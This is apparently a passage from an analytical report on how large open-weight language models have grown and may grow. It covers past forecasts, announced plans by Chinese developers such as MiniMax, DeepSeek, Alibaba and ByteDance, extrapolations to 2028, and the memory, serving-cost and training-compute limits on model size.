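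Others worry about how the government might use the approval system later. This concern is hard to dismiss, because officials who approve every open release automatically could stop doing so without a new law. It is also uncertain whether a custom licence like Kimi K3's would count as open source under the rule. Chinese companies have set every size record since December 2024, so if the ministry changed how it handles approvals, the record could stop growing for everyone outside China, though models people have already downloaded would not be affected.

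## How large future open-weight models may become

If the record size keeps growing at its recent rates, the largest open-weight model will have about 5.6 to 7.6 trillion parameters in July 2027 and 11 to 20 trillion in July 2028. Several Chinese companies plan models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters or have reportedly started training them. None appears to have promised to publish the weights of any specific model of that size.

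### How past forecasts turned out

In 2024, the leading models seemed to be shrinking. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times the size of GPT-3. If that growth had continued, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

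Erdil gave several reasons for the reversal. ChatGPT brought far more users than developers had expected, so they saved money by training smaller models on more text and by having small models imitate large ones. Developers had also concluded from the Chinchilla study that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Reasoning models write many tokens that users never see, which makes fast, cheap generation more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training text instead of adding parameters.

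Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last. Developers could switch to the Chinchilla rule only once, and demand was unlikely to jump so quickly again. Better chips would make larger models affordable, and very small models might lose coherence in long texts or miss complex patterns, however long they reasoned.

Erdil was right about open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 came out later in the month he wrote, and the record parameter count is now seven times what it was then. But his reasons didn't include sparsity, which has let developers add parameters without adding nearly as much computation.

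Erdil's numerical forecasts are harder to grade. He gave 80% odds that most of the next generation of leading models, expected in early 2025, would be larger than GPT-4. Most of those models were closed, and their sizes are still secret. No competitive open-weight model passed 1.8 trillion parameters until Kimi K3. His other forecast was 60% odds that model sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years, a period that runs into 2028.

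In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the race for more parameters to chipmakers' earlier race for higher clock speeds, which reached a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The comparison has held up fairly well for computation per token, which is lower in Kimi K3 than in BLOOM, but not for total parameters.

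The thinly traded play-money market *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) is a more precise test. It opened on 11 November 2025, when Kimi K2 held the record, and counted only models that were "pretty good". The table compares some of its odds with the outcome at the deadline and a month later.

| Size of largest open model | Odds | Reached before July 2026? | Reached by the end of July? |
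|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion or more | 82% | yes | yes |
| 2 trillion or more | 65% | no | yes |
| 2.5 trillion or more | 54% | no | yes |
| 3 trillion or more | 46% | no | no |
| 4 trillion or more | 35% | no | no |
| 5 trillion or more | 21% | no | no |

DeepSeek V4-Pro passed the first threshold in April with 1.6 trillion parameters and still held the record at the deadline. Traders had expected much more growth, with odds that imply a median forecast of about 2.75 trillion. Moonshot AI posted Kimi K3's weights 27 days after the deadline. That model's 2.8 trillion parameters almost exactly matched the median, so a single release date can determine whether a forecast of the record on a given day looks good or bad.

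### Announced and reported plans

| Developer | Size | Status | Best source | Promise of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 2.74 trillion | launched, weights not yet out | the company | yes, after safety tests |
| DeepSeek | about 2 trillion | in training in September | press report | none for this model |
| DeepSeek | 8 trillion | planned | press report of remarks to investors | none for this model |
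| Alibaba | 5 to 10 trillion | planned | chief executive's public speech | none reported |
| ByteDance | up to 10 trillion | early training in August | unnamed sources | none reported |

MiniMax is the only one of these companies to have launched the model it planned, and it did so late. In July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report, based on two people familiar with the project, that the model would have 2.7 trillion parameters. MiniMax called it M3 Pro internally and might release it openly as early as the third quarter, according to the report. On a results call in August, MiniMax put the size at about 3 trillion parameters, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). The model it released in October was much smaller, with 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open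 weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

MiniMax launched the large model in early December as M4, with 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active parameters. It plans to release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). On 4 December, neither the weights nor the licence was available, according to the forum post *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026). In MiniMax's comparison, M4 beat every open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks, so it would probably count as competitive. But it is slightly smaller than Kimi K3, so it wouldn't break the size record.

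DeepSeek reportedly plans to build a model with 8 trillion parameters. Huxiu, citing the American technology news site The Information, says DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors about the plan at a recent meeting. The evidence is a second-hand account of private remarks to investors from whom Liang was seeking money. DeepSeek does have more money for such a project than before. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion that included state-backed investors. DeepSeek has also said in general terms that it will keep releasing weights, subject to the safety conditions it set out in December.

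Alibaba's plan has the strongest source, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced it in a speech on 22 September. The company expects its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters (Alibaba, 2026). But such a wide range suggests it hadn't settled on a design, and it has since kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

Reports differ on how far ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had got with plans for a multi-trillion-parameter model. On 6 August, 晚点 LatePost's *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置* reported that the company was still discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters and might never release it. Some staff thought it better to jump to several times their rivals' size than to keep chasing them at the same size, and one person close to the team compared the plan to a gamble. A day later, the Financial Times reported, citing three people, that training had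 already begun on a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. According to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), the main training would usually take three to six months, and ByteDance would decide the exact size later. ByteDance had not commented by that evening, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026).

Huxiu suggests that developers want larger models for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent may have to search, read, write code and fix errors in one task, and a weakness in any of these skills can make the whole task fail. A model with more parameters could plausibly cover more of these skills, but reinforcement learning on long tasks may matter just as much. Some of the growth may also be for publicity. Huxiu compares the parameter count to a fighter's power rating in a video game, which players notice first even though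 they know it leaves a lot out.

### Estimates of closed models

The most widely repeated figures for current closed models are about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for its Fable 5. Both come from the Financial Times report on ByteDance, which attributes them to industry estimates. 凤凰网科技's summary of the report gives no method or margin of error, and Anthropic hasn't published either size. The figure of about 10 trillion for OpenAI's Astra has weaker support, since Huxiu describes it as a rumour.

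Estimates with a published method are also very uncertain. Erdil used GPT-4o's speed and price to estimate that it had roughly 200 billion parameters. The model generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply NVIDIA H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and found that a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's figures. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

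The real error could be larger, because scaling GPT-4 down in this way assumes that the ratio of total to active parameters stays about the same. Open models show that this assumption can fail badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters. Kimi K3 costs the same and has seven times that many. MiniMax M4 is almost as large as Kimi K3, but TechNode lists its price as $3.10. Improvements in chips since 2024 explain part of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3, but not the difference between Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4.

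Bojie Li's method, which tests models on obscure facts, tracks total parameters better, but its 90% range still extends a factor of three in each direction. If the figure for Mythos 5 were that reliable, the model could have from 2.7 to 24 trillion parameters. At the low end, it would be slightly smaller than Kimi K3.

If the 8 trillion figure is accurate, it is 4.4 times the 1.8 trillion parameters reported for GPT-4. That is growth of about 1.5 times a year since March 2023, slower than that of open-weight models, which started far behind. Open developers may therefore still be catching up with sizes that closed developers have already tried, as they did with GPT-3 before the open-weight record stalled in 2022.

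### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast multiplies Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters by a constant factor each year. The record size for an open-weight model has roughly doubled each year since 2022, and grew 2.7-fold in the year to July 2026. The table also extends a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eight record sizes from BLOOM to Kimi K3. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up half a terabyte.

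| Method | July 2027 | Storage | July 2028 | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year from Kimi K3 | 5.6 trillion | 2.8 TB | 11.2 trillion | 5.6 TB |
| 2.7 times a year from Kimi K3 | 7.6 trillion | 3.8 TB | 20.4 trillion | 10.2 TB |
| Fitted line, 2.1 times a year | 4.3 trillion | 2.1 TB | 8.9 trillion | 4.4 TB |

The fitted line grows slightly faster than the first row but gives lower sizes, because Kimi K3 is about a third larger than the line predicts for July 2026. Forecasts that start from a new record tend to be too high. The rate of 2.7 times a year is also the least reliable of the three, since it covers only one year.

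The reported plans fit the 2027 forecasts, although a developer would have to finish and release one of the models within about seven months. The highest forecast for 2028 is twice the largest size in any of the plans. Actual files would probably be somewhat larger than the table shows, since Kimi K3's files are about an eighth larger than they would be at 4 bits per parameter.

### Memory and serving cost

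The memory needed for the weights alone doesn't set a firm limit on model size in this range. Moonshot AI already recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Sixty-four accelerators with 288 GB each have 18.4 TB of memory, enough for the 20.4-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. But a larger model leaves less memory for users' text, so each accelerator can serve fewer people at once.

Chinese developers have less memory to work with. MiniMax calls the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, a primary constraint on its research, partly because China has relatively little of it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about 144 gigabytes, half as much as NVIDIA's GB300. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need at least 35 of the Huawei chips to hold its weights.

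MiniMax used a new attention design in M4 that cut the key-value cache, the model's record of earlier text, to a quarter of its previous size per token. The system moves most of the cache to solid-state disks and keeps only frequently used parts in fast memory. M4 predicts which parts the next layer will need and loads them while the current layer is computing, so that reading from disk doesn't delay the chip. Techniques like these leave more fast memory for parameters.

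MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's chip produces three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 on the GB300 when each user receives 100 tokens a second. But above about 130 tokens a second per user, it falls behind DeepSeek V4-Pro on the GB300, according to *MiniMax M4 출시*. Even so, M4's low price suggests that a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters can be much cheaper to serve than Kimi K3. Its smaller active parameter count, 66 billion compared with Kimi K3's 104 billion, probably helps.

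Cost is more likely to stop growth well above 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and generate only 10 to 20 tokens a second. That is close to the cost of hiring a person for some tasks, so Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer. Erdil extrapolated from GPT-4, and a sparser model on newer chips would cost less. But the choice between more parameters and more reasoning will remain. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) describes Chinese developers as already competing less on size alone and more on cost and later training.

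### Training compute and text

The compute that a 10-trillion-parameter model needs depends heavily on how much text it learns from. With M4's ratio of total to active parameters, it would use about 241 billion parameters per token. Training it on 32 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro, would take:

6 × 241 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is only slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 10,000 H800s would take about five months and cost roughly $76 million to rent. A company with billions of dollars could easily afford this if it could get the chips.

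But the model would then have only about 3 training tokens per total parameter, while DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and V4-Pro had 15 to 22. Keeping the ratio at 20 would take 200 trillion tokens and 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times as much. Training on the same chips would take over two and a half years. Nobody has shown that sparse models need 20 tokens per total parameter, so the true requirement could be anywhere between 3 and 20. A developer that can't find more good text may end up with many poorly trained experts.

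If the trend from Kimi K2's sparsity experiment continued, quadrupling the number of experts without increasing computation per token would cut the compute needed for a given prediction error by only about 30%. Growth from 2.8 to 11 trillion parameters will therefore probably include an increase in active parameters, as the growth from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 did.

Pretraining also shares chips with other work. Reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30% to 40% of the compute that MiniMax spends on research and development, and the company says it reached power limits on several kinds of chip while developing M4. Wu said in September that tight supply chains for data centres were slowing the growth of Alibaba's computing capacity (澎湃新闻, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW*, 2026). Alibaba expects mass production of its own V900 chip to begin in 2027, and describes the chip as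 three times as powerful as its predecessor. If the chips and data-centre supplies arrive on time, limited compute may delay models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters but is unlikely to prevent them.

### If the largest models stay closed

The record size for open-weight models can stop growing even if developers keep building larger models, because closed models don't count towards it. For example, the record grew by only 2% in the fourteen months between BLOOM and Falcon-180B. OpenAI launched GPT-4 during that period, in March 2023, and if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, it was about ten times as large as GPT-3.

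A similar split could easily happen in 2027. Suppose ByteDance and Alibaba both finish models with 10 trillion parameters and sell access without publishing the weights, while DeepSeek builds an 8-trillion-parameter model but decides it is too capable at cyberattacks to release. The largest Chinese model would then be more than three times the size of Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 would still hold the open-weight record at 2.8 trillion. If nobody broke that record by July 2028, its average growth since BLOOM would fall from a factor of 2 per year to 1.6.

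Very few companies would have to change their minds for this to happen, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have set every size record since December 2024. Larger models also cost more to develop, which gives their owners more reason to keep other companies from hosting them. But a company behind its rivals can use an open release to win developers. If DeepSeek published a competitive model with 8 trillion parameters, the record would rise 2.9-fold, more than it grew in the year to July 2026.
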